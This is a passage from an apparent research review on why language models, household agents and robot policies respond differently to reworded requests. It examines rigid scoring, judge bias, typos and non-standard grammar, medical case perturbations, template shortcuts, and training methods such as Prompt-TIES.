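A policy can also depend on its instruction without using the words to locate the requested object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object and kept the wording the same. In the policy π0.5, the attention linked to the object's name shifted to the object's new position, but the arm usually went to where the object had been during training.

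The researchers then separately blocked the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. This fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement. The policy was therefore using information about the object's position, but a learned link between the instruction and the old place usually overrode it. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route did almost no harm (199 successes in 200 attempts), so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

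Nobody has run a similar experiment on the ALFWorld agents. Their knowledge that a novel is a book may not affect which actions they choose, or a habit of waiting for the exact label may override that knowledge.

### What changes of vocabulary reveal about style

The largest losses in ALFWorld came from noun swaps such as "novel" for "book", which don't make a request more formal or less grammatical, so these losses are not direct evidence about style. They are relevant to style only when a change of tone or dialect also changes the nouns, as when one person writes "trash can" and another writes "refuse receptacle".

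The action rewordings are closer to changes in style. Polite requests and rearranged clauses did little harm to the ALFWorld agents, while indirect questions and hints did more. ALFWorld-Para includes no slang, typos or faulty grammar.

The robot study includes typos and conversational phrasing, but it measured the effect of typos only for OpenVLA on the bowl tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scored 8 points lower with conversational phrasing in the suite of varied goals. Many of these rewrites also change the sentence structure. One begins "the plate is where i want the black bowl" and ends "could you do that", so its effect can't be attributed to politeness. OpenVLA may have learned the whole sentence pattern as a cue for the movement, in which case almost any change of style could disrupt it. A general assistant has been trained on far more ways of phrasing a request, so these losses are a poor guide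 to how it would respond.

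## How much of the effect comes from the test

An agent's score can fall after a rewording even when the agent performs no worse. The scoring may reject a good answer because of its phrasing, or the rewording may have changed the task. Researchers studying language models more broadly have tried to measure both problems, and their boldest claim is about scoring.

### "Fifty years" and "50 years"

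In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Three benchmarks are multiple-choice, and three require written answers about stories, mathematics and facts. They used twelve prompt templates for each benchmark, where a template is the text around the question, such as an instruction to review the options and pick one.

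Most of the benchmarks were scored in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions is log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. For the questions about stories, the traditional method is F1, a word-overlap score. The other method used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer.

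Suppose the reference answer is "50 years" and the model outputs "Fifty years". One of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. If another template leads the same model to output "50 years", F1 doubles to 1, even though both answers are correct.

The effect on multiple-choice questions was larger. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. With the judge, it averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. (The paper gives the judge's range as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a deviation across twelve templates. It probably should be 0.017.) Guessing among four options would also score 25%, so log-likelihood scoring measured almost nothing with the worst template. This can happen when a template asks for a reply that begins "I have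 chosen option". The model is likely to start with those words instead of a bare letter, so the probabilities of the letters at that point mean little.

Rigid scoring also scrambled the ranking of the models. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings under every pair of templates, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
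| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The traditional scorer for MATH simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, and it did as well as the judge. So a scorer needs to recognise equivalent answers, but it doesn't have to be a language model. The judge also made the scores of two older models, including Llama 2, more stable, so the improvement doesn't depend on newer models being more robust.

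### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

Hua and colleagues read the other 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter, and they have a point, because twelve templates give each question many chances to change. Their agreement statistic, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, implies that two templates picked at random disagreed on at most about 9% of questions. (Kappa compares actual disagreement with chance disagreement, which can't exceed 50% for a right-or-wrong outcome, and 0.19 × 50% is about 9%.) The models always chose the most probable next word, so randomness in their output should explain little of the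 disagreement. Some may come from the students' marking errors, but switches remain even with better scoring.

The templates also left the question unchanged. One put the instruction "channel your inner detective" before the original question. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when users mistype a name or hint at what they want. In question answering with retrieved documents, more lenient scoring shrank the losses from informal wording but did not remove them.

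Phrasing is much less likely to cause scoring errors when a benchmark grades agents by the final state of a mailbox or by software tests, but these checks can still be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 57 runs that the benchmark OSWorld had counted as failures. Eight had solved the task in a way the checker didn't recognise, and two involved broken tasks. The same audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in a database. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that test suites can reject correct programs, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that poor tests can also pass incorrect ones.

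A checker's errors create a false drop only if they depend on the wording. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the true success rates with the original and the variant, and let $f$ be the share of real successes that the checker rejects. If $f$ is the same for both wordings, the measured drop is:

$$(1-f)(s-s')$$

If a test wrongly fails the same share of correct solutions however the request is worded, its errors make the measured drop slightly smaller and leave the relative drop unchanged. Text scoring can violate this condition, as exact match did in the question-answering tests. A database check doesn't use the agent's reply, so its errors are less likely to vary with wording, though they could if a rewording led the agent to an unusual but valid solution.

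Replacing a rigid scorer with a judge adds a second model that may itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded the instructions to 25 model judges, for example from asking whether a statement is "factually correct" to asking whether it is "accurate". When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, their agreement with themselves was 18 percentage points lower across two wordings than across repeats of the same wording. The gap was 6 points for checking facts and 3 to 5 points for choosing between two texts.

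This instability doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' result. They gave their judge a reference answer and kept its instructions fixed, so the wording of those instructions can't explain differences between templates. Human markers also agreed closely with the judge on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate. The instability matters more when a judge rates quality without a reference answer, or when someone compares scores from studies that used different judging instructions.

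### Faulty grammar and typos together

Most experiments change one thing about a request, but the same person may use unusual grammar and also make typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models) the same tasks in clean English, with English-as-a-second-language (ESL) style grammar, with typos, and with both. One program imitated English learners with eight different first languages, and another added typos at three levels of severity.

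To compare the combined loss with the separate losses, Liu and colleagues calculated:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop from the clean score. If $\delta$ is about zero, the losses are additive. If it is positive, the losses are subadditive, so the two changes together do less harm than the sum of their separate losses. If it is negative, they do more harm than that sum.

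GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. French-style grammar lowered this by 9.4 points, severe typos by 5.8, and both together by 16.1. The separate losses sum to 15.2 points, 0.9 less than the combined loss ($\delta$ = −0.9), so they are close to additive. Across all models, losses on GSM8K were additive on average, while those on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag were subadditive.

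Losses can be subadditive even when neither fault protects against the other, because a question can fail only once. If grammar ruins a share $a$ of the $P$ correct answers and typos independently ruin a share $b$, the combined loss is $P(a+b-ab)$ and $\delta$ equals $Pab$, which is always positive. Guessing on multiple-choice questions also limits how far scores can fall. Both faults together generally did more harm than either alone, so a test with only typos understates the loss for someone who also writes non-standard grammar.

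### A loss that strong and weak models share

The GSM8K scores also suggest that some of the grammar rewrites damaged the problems. These are the results for the Arabic-style setting and for severe typos, with relative drops in brackets:

| Model | Clean | Arabic-style grammar | Severe typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% (−26%) | 91.0% (−6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 69.6% (−27%) | 88.9% (−7%) |
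| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 60.2% (−31%) | 68.1% (−22%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 54.5% (−29%) | 58.1% (−24%) |

Typos hurt the small models three to four times as much as the large ones, as one would expect if stronger models are better at reading misspelt words. With the grammar rewrites, all four models lost between a quarter and a third of their correct answers. Even a capable model that can understand odd word order cannot recover a quantity that the rewrite dropped.

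Liu and colleagues' own checks also suggest that the rewrites damaged some problems. Two raters, with a third to settle disagreements, judged that only 60 to 73% of the grammar rewrites kept both the meaning and the key information, depending on the first language imitated. The rest may still be solvable. The raters passed only 63% of the severe typo versions, yet GPT-5.2 lost just 6% of its correct answers on those. The pass rates are averages over six benchmarks, so the rate for GSM8K alone could be quite different. Comparing which problems each model failed would be more decisive. If all four models failed the same problems, the rewrites were probably at fault.

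### One set of typos, several scorers

On tasks with no single right answer, the effect depended heavily on how Liu and colleagues scored the responses. Severe typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 26 percentage points on IFEval but by 1 point on AlpacaFarm.

IFEval uses a program to check whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, such as including a particular word. If a typo turns the required "invoice" into "invocie", a model that copies the misspelling fails the check. AlpacaFarm uses a model to judge whether a reply is better than a fixed reference reply, so a helpful answer can win even if it misses a detail. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but neither figure is a general measure of the effect of typos.

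On MT-Bench, a judge rates replies in a conversation from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.22 points with severe typos and by 0.47 with the grammar rewrites. When Liu and colleagues had people rate 96 replies, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.90 points on average, about four times the drop from typos.

These errors may not have been random, so they may not cancel out as random errors mostly would. The judge scored replies to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than people did, and replies to misspelt prompts 0.32 points lower. If those differences are accurate, the judge would score replies to misspelt prompts 0.69 points lower even if they were equally good. The evidence for this bias is thin, because each condition had only 24 replies and they came from different tasks. Researchers should still check a judge separately for each prompt style, because an overall average can hide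 such a bias. Over all 96 replies, the judge and the people had exactly the same average.

### When people change their judgement too

A careful person might also respond differently if a rewrite alters something relevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares people's responses with models' responses in medicine. The researchers gave 800 versions of patient cases to 36 medical students and four models, including GPT-4. Some versions changed the patient's gender or the tone. Others turned the case into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, or into a summary of that conversation. For each version, the students and models answered whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral.

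Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models responded more to gender and tone, and people more to changes in format. After reading summaries, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often, and tests and other resources 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed.

The students may have had good reason to change their minds. A simulated doctor can fail to ask about a symptom, so the summary omits it and the case looks milder. If that happened, the students' response was sensible, and the models' steadiness was not a strength. If the summaries kept everything relevant, the students were wrong to change their minds. Gourabathina and colleagues consider lost information a possible explanation but don't establish it.

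Changes of tone can also alter the evidence. A small model, Llama-3-8B, added words such as "maybe" and "I think" to make patients sound uncertain. A patient who writes "I think I've had a fever, maybe three days" gives weaker evidence than one who writes "I've had a fever for three days", and a doctor might reasonably want to check. The "colourful" versions added "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound more severe. In an email request, by contrast, "maybe you could forward this" still asks for the same message to go to the same person.

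The comparison of tone effects also has a statistical problem because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to another. Mutual information can't exceed the variety in the answers, and the models almost never recommended self-management. A model that answers yes in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits, while a person who answers yes half the time and changes one answer in five scores 0.28. Lower mutual information therefore doesn't show that the models were less stable on this question. The same problem affects the question about tests and referrals, where the models nearly always answered yes.

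### Tone compared with an ordinary paraphrase

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gender and tone tests on two Llama models and added a control. For every altered case, a model also paraphrased the original neutrally, changing about the same share of the text. Of 120 statistical tests of whether gender or tone mattered more than neutral paraphrasing, only five were significant, all for the colourful tone on the smaller model.

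Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 showed more variation than rerunning the original did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more than neutral paraphrasing did. The models seem to have responded mostly to rewording in general, with little extra effect from the particular kind. Comparing the altered cases only with reruns would have made the kind of rewording look more important.

The smaller model was still not robust to rewording. It gave a different answer about self-management in 6% of cases when neutral paraphrases changed 5% of the text, and in 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues used only 100 cases, so they could have missed moderate effects of tone. Any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would also have made tone look less important by comparison.

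A second medical study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, with five somewhat newer models from 2024 and 2025. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did. Colourful language lowered this agreement by 10 percentage points.

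To exclude rewrites that changed a case's medical meaning, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the gender and tone changes, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, Llama 3.3 lost 3.5 and MedGemma lost 1.3. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0.

The physicians' score rose by 0.8 points on the same cases, but this is weak evidence about whether people are steadier than models, because the filter had removed every case in which the physicians' majority recommendation changed and had not done the same for the models. The models' losses are more informative because they occurred in cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Even in those cases, a rewrite may have made a clear case borderline without changing the majority vote. None of the rewrites was a neutral paraphrase,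 so some of the loss might have occurred with any rewording.

None of the agent experiments described so far also gave the reworded requests to human assistants. If people also left a task undone after an indirect email request, the request was probably unclear, but if they completed it, the agent's failure would be hard to blame on the request.

### Controls for a sound test

A convincing experiment on style needs these controls:

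- A neutral paraphrase that changes as much text as the style variant does. Yang and colleagues matched the two to within half a percentage point where they could. Chen and colleagues did include plain rewrites in their email tests, but a direct version of an already direct request probably changes far fewer words than a hint does.
- Human checks of the rewrites for every style and benchmark, with the results reported again after removing the failures. The choice of rewriting model matters a great deal. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), 96% of one model's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 78% and 62% for two others. Automated checks can be reassuring, as in *Brittlebench* (2026), where GPT-5 found only 5 failures in 2,400 rewrites, but a checker may overlook the same details as the model that wrote them.
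- The same facts in every version, as in the coding experiment that separated casual wording from missing fields.
- A scorer that accepts any correct outcome, with people checking a sample of its verdicts for each style.
- Combined changes, if the researchers intend to draw conclusions about users who make several kinds of error at once.
- People doing the same tasks with the same wordings, at least for a sample.
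- Repeated runs of the original wording, and paired differences without a cap that hides improvements.

Repeated runs also show how small an effect the experiment can detect. If a share $d$ of outcomes switches between two identical runs of $n$ tasks, the smallest drop that a paired test will find 80% of the time is about:

$$2.8\sqrt{d/n}$$

In the robot experiments of Li and colleagues, 21 of 500 outcomes differed between two identical runs, so the smallest drop the experiments could reliably detect was 2.6 percentage points. Agents that operate websites are less consistent. In the study described earlier, about 13% of their outcomes changed between identical runs. With 50 tasks and one run per wording, an experiment on such an agent would usually miss any drop smaller than 14 points. Detecting a drop of 5 points would take about 400 tasks, and more if the rewording causes some tasks to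 fail and others to succeed.

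## Where the dependence on wording comes from

Better tests shrink the effect of wording but don't eliminate it, and the rest must come from the systems themselves. The usual suspected cause is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives a simple example, in which a language model was trained to tell computer code from prose using code in Spanish and prose in English. When given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted the texts by language instead.

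A sentence pattern could mislead a model in the same way. If most geography questions in the training data follow one pattern, a model can learn to answer any question in that pattern with a place name, whatever the words mean. The rerankers that seemed to favour search-box wording may be an example of this.

### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, built such a link into a model's training on purpose. They described sentences by part-of-speech templates, which record the grammatical type of each word and ignore the word itself. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, name, participle, and so does "Whereabouts is Rome situated?" A template $t$ is a potential shortcut for a subject area $d$ if it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

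$$P(t \mid d) \gg P(t)$$

The training data consisted of 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. There were 17 kinds of fact, each with its own single template. If all 17 were equally common, $P(t \mid d)$ would be 1 and $P(t)$ about 0.06, so the link between template and kind of fact was nearly as strong as it could be.

The researchers trained open OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters on these sentences and tested them under five conditions. The table illustrates each condition with a simple question and gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model. A score is the share of prompts for which the model produced the expected name, such as "France" for Paris.

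| Condition | Example | Subject's own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

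The model showed both signs of surface-level generalisation. A paraphrase lowered its score from 0.92 to 0.75, which is over-sensitivity. This loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 40 points for the smallest to 10 for the largest. Antonyms hardly lowered the score, which is over-stability. "France" doesn't answer "Where is Paris undefined?", so a model that followed the meaning should have scored far below 0.90. Using another subject's template lowered the score by 41 points, although the sentence still made sense.

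### When the template is the only clue

Shaib and colleagues wrote every training template as a neutral statement, rather than a question like "Where is Paris located?", so that individual words wouldn't give away the subject. The one for countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Its wording doesn't mention countries, so the template was the model's only clue to which of Paris's many associations it should name. In one test, the researchers put Catalonia into a template used for facts about what type of thing something is. The model answered "province", which was reasonable given its training but counted as an error because the expected answer was "Spain".

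The antonym result also calls for some caution. The antonym version of the country sentence describes Paris as "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its partner. Lacking a detachment is close to having an attachment, so this barely reverses the meaning. Another version, in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object, reverses it more clearly, but the model still has to finish the sentence, and every sentence in its training ended with the partner's name.

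Grammar alone can't explain the scores either. The prompts made of random words have the same template as the training sentences, yet the model scored only 0.22 on them. Unlike random words, antonyms stay on the same topic, as "detachment" does with "association". The model therefore seems to have learned a mixture of grammar and vocabulary.

The model may also have recalled some pairs of names. Paris and France often appear together in Wikipedia, so a model trained on it can produce "France" without using the rest of the sentence. That would explain why the model still got about half the pairs right with the wrong template. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only recalled pairs would have scored equally well with every template.

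### Models already in use

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public training collection that puts each dataset into a fixed set of templates. In one task, Sentiment140, the model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral. After the researchers replaced words in the templates with synonyms, GPT-4o labelled 69% of tweets correctly with templates they classed as familiar and 36% with the other templates. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 85% and 48%.

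The way they sorted the templates largely guarantees such a gap. They couldn't know which templates a model associated with which task, so they inferred this from its answers. If a model labelled a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, the first three counted as familiar for that tweet. But a prompt that failed once will probably fail again after a small edit, whatever caused the failure. The method would therefore find a gap in any model whose errors vary with the template. It confirms that models are sensitive to wording but doesn't identify the cause.

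The samples also seem to be tiny. All of GPT-4o-mini's scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of an eighth or a ninth, as they would be with eight or nine prompts per group. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could confirm only that OLMo-2 had trained on these tasks. They didn't test any reasoning models.

Some individual answers are more convincing. For example, when the researchers asked how the attitude of a tweet would "not be labeled", GPT-4o-mini replied that it would likely be labeled positive, which answers the opposite question.

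### How strong the link has to be

Real training data rarely ties a sentence pattern completely to one subject. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of this link using artificial facts about people. Each question about someone's profession used one fixed template with probability $\rho$ and a random template otherwise. As $\rho$ rose, most methods for detecting a model's false answers worked less well, and one went from nearly perfect to very poor. A partial link can therefore do harm too, but the experiment measured how easily researchers could detect errors, not how often rewording caused them.

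Training on a single wording doesn't always make a model depend on that wording. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, always with the same prompt template. The models kept their improvement under every rewording of the prompt, and the larger models' results barely changed.

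The formula above suggests why. When every training example has the same template, $P(t \mid d)$ and $P(t)$ are both 1, so the template carries no information about the answer and the model gains nothing by relying on it. Shaib and colleagues' templates did predict the answer, as did the fixed sentences in robot training. The dependence may therefore come from how well the wording predicts the task, not from how few wordings the training data contains. This is a conjecture from very different tasks, and the household agents don't fully fit it. Each of their templates belonged to one kind of chore, but most rewordings of the action lowered their performance only a little.

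### Unstable combinations of words

Two other accounts concern how a small change in wording changes a trained model's answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide a model's output into contributions from combinations of words. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, though neither word suggests that on its own.

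To measure this, the researchers hide some of the words and record the output $v$, which is the log odds that the model gives the correct next token. The joint effect of the two words is:

$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If $v$ is 3.0 with both words visible, 0.4 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the joint effect is 2.5. For a set $S$ of any size, the formula becomes:

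$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

The model's full output equals its output with every word hidden plus the effects of all the sets of words. Qin and colleagues then change the prompt slightly and calculate the effects again. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (0.62 to 0.61), but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

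Their sensitivity score averages the following quantity over all combinations with a sizeable effect, where $I$ and $I'$ are the effects before and after the change:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

The measure is 0 if an effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The 50 open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, which corresponds to more than a fourfold change in an effect that keeps its sign. Most effects changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

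Instruction training, larger size, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense design all lowered the score. In a dense design, all the parameters process every token, unlike in a mixture of experts. All four factors mainly stabilized combinations of a few words and did little for combinations of many. The pattern was the same for paraphrases as for formatting changes.

This account shows where the instability occurs but doesn't explain how it arises. The effects would add up to the output of any function, even a program that ignores meaning, so they need not correspond to any step inside the model. Part of the pattern may also come from arithmetic, because the effect of $n$ words combines $2^n$ outputs. If a formatting change shifted each output by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect would typically shift by $2^{n/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two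 words and $16\sigma$ for eight. Unless larger combinations also had proportionally larger effects, they would look less stable even if the model treated combinations of every size alike.

### Same meaning, different internal states

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at what happens between a model's layers. Each layer turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ the difference between them, and $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ the probability of the answer $y$. If the difference is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

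$$\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}$ measures how strongly the answer reacts to each number in the hidden state. Within this approximation, the gap between the two log probabilities can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of the difference:

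$$\|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

An answer is equally probable after both prompts if the model turns them into the same hidden state, because $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is then zero. Liu and Chu found that the states move apart as they pass through the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models don't group prompts by meaning in this way.

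But the gap can be much smaller than the limit. It reaches the limit only if the hidden state moves in exactly the direction to which the answer is most sensitive. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a movement in a random direction would typically produce a gap of about 2% of the limit. The approximation also requires a small distance, and 70 is hardly small.

The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length 1, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart. They didn't scale the language model's states this way, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Hidden states generally get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them would grow even if the angle between them stayed the same.

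Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of its variant and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66. Replacing it at three quarters reduced the gap to 0.73, so the probabilities differed by a factor of 2 instead of 12. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state, but copying one prompt's state into another would bring the outputs closer in almost any model.

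Part of the sensitivity they measured comes simply from how the templates end. Some of their twelve templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. A letter naturally follows "Answer:" but not the last option, so its probability ought to differ between the two kinds of template. This may be one reason why the template explained more of the variation in the output than the question did in most of the models. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and mostly old.

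### Training on several wordings at once

More varied training is the obvious remedy. Shaib and colleagues want to study training on a wider range of sentence patterns but haven't tested it, according to MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. *Position* (2026) argues for training models directly to respond consistently to paraphrases.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained four models on 48 datasets, most with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks and templates were new to them. Performance varied with wording mainly because different questions had different best and worst templates, not because some templates were worse overall. When Sadrieh averaged each template's results over all questions before comparing templates, the gap between the best and worst was on average 54% smaller than the gap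 for individual questions.

Each wording of a training example produces a gradient, which is a list of small corrections to the model's parameters, and ordinary training averages these lists. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced corrections in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the size of the corrections by about a fifth. This is less conflict than random signs would produce, since five lists with random signs would conflict on 94% of the parameters.

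Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the corrections to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the corrections that have the same sign as the sum.

If three wordings call for corrections of +4, +3 and −1, the ordinary average is +2, but Prompt-TIES makes a correction of +3.5.

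The table gives results for the two small models. The score, out of 100, measures overlap with the reference answer. The variance measures how much the score on a single question changes with the template, excluding questions the model never gets right.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B: score | Variance | Qwen3 0.6B: score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 48.1 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 0.133 |
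| Several wordings, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| Several wordings of an example together | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| The same, with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance on unfamiliar tasks and wordings, and it scored less than a point below ordinary training on the same batches. Shuffling the wordings gave the best scores but left the variance much higher. More consistent answers aren't always better, however. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which the Llama model trained with shuffled wordings had been especially inconsistent. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those answers was wrong.

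The gain also depends on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh checked only whether the model ranked the correct option first, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. Sadrieh prefers the overlap score because users receive written answers, not rankings. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't explain why Prompt-TIES halves the variance under the overlap score and reduces it so little under the ranking score.

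Of the two models with 8 billion parameters, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by 23% for Llama but did not lower it for Qwen. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged, and suspects that LoRA interferes with the merging. Model size could equally be the reason, since no large model had all its parameters trained. Prompt-TIES also needs more memory, because it stores a separate gradient for every wording.

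Methods that reward consistency directly did less well. One penalises a model when its output probabilities change with the wording of a request. It made the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. Li and colleagues likewise found that a consistency penalty brought no measurable improvement when they trained a robot policy on paraphrases.

Another method pulls together the hidden states of different wordings of the same example, so it offers a test of Liu and Chu's account. When Sadrieh applied it at the end of the prompt, the hidden states became much more similar, relative to those of other examples. But the variance stayed the same or rose slightly, and Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points. If the distance between hidden states were the main cause of the sensitivity, reducing it should have helped.

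### Whether narrow data was the cause

Sadrieh's results only partly support the idea that the dependence comes from training on too few wordings. On new examples of familiar tasks with familiar wordings, training the small models on all the available wordings cut the variance by 54 to 61% compared with the average of three single-wording runs. On new tasks with new wordings, it cut the variance by only 11 to 12%. The models mostly learned to handle the wordings they had practised. They also trained for several times as many steps as the single-wording models, so the extra training may explain part of even the smaller reduction.

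Training on paraphrases does help somewhat with new wordings. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, who matched the amount of training, paraphrases improved a robot's success by 9.6 points on wordings used in training and by 4.8 points on wordings left out. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases from one model also made it more accurate on paraphrases written by other models.

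Prompt-TIES suggests that the data isn't the only cause. It used the same examples and wordings as ordinary training and lowered the variance by changing only how the model learned from them. A model trained on varied wordings can evidently still depend on them, much as the household agents had learned that a novel is a book but still didn't pick it up.

A direct test would vary only the link between wording and subject. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same facts, with the same templates and number of steps, and make the link stronger in each successive copy, as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* did with professions. Each sentence would have to name the kind of fact it asks for, so that the template was never the only clue. Shaib and colleagues had no copy of their model trained with the templates shuffled across subjects, so nobody knows how much of the 17-point loss from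 paraphrasing would have occurred without the link. All the language models in these experiments answered single prompts, so researchers could then give the trained copies a mailbox or a search tool to test whether the link also matters for agents.
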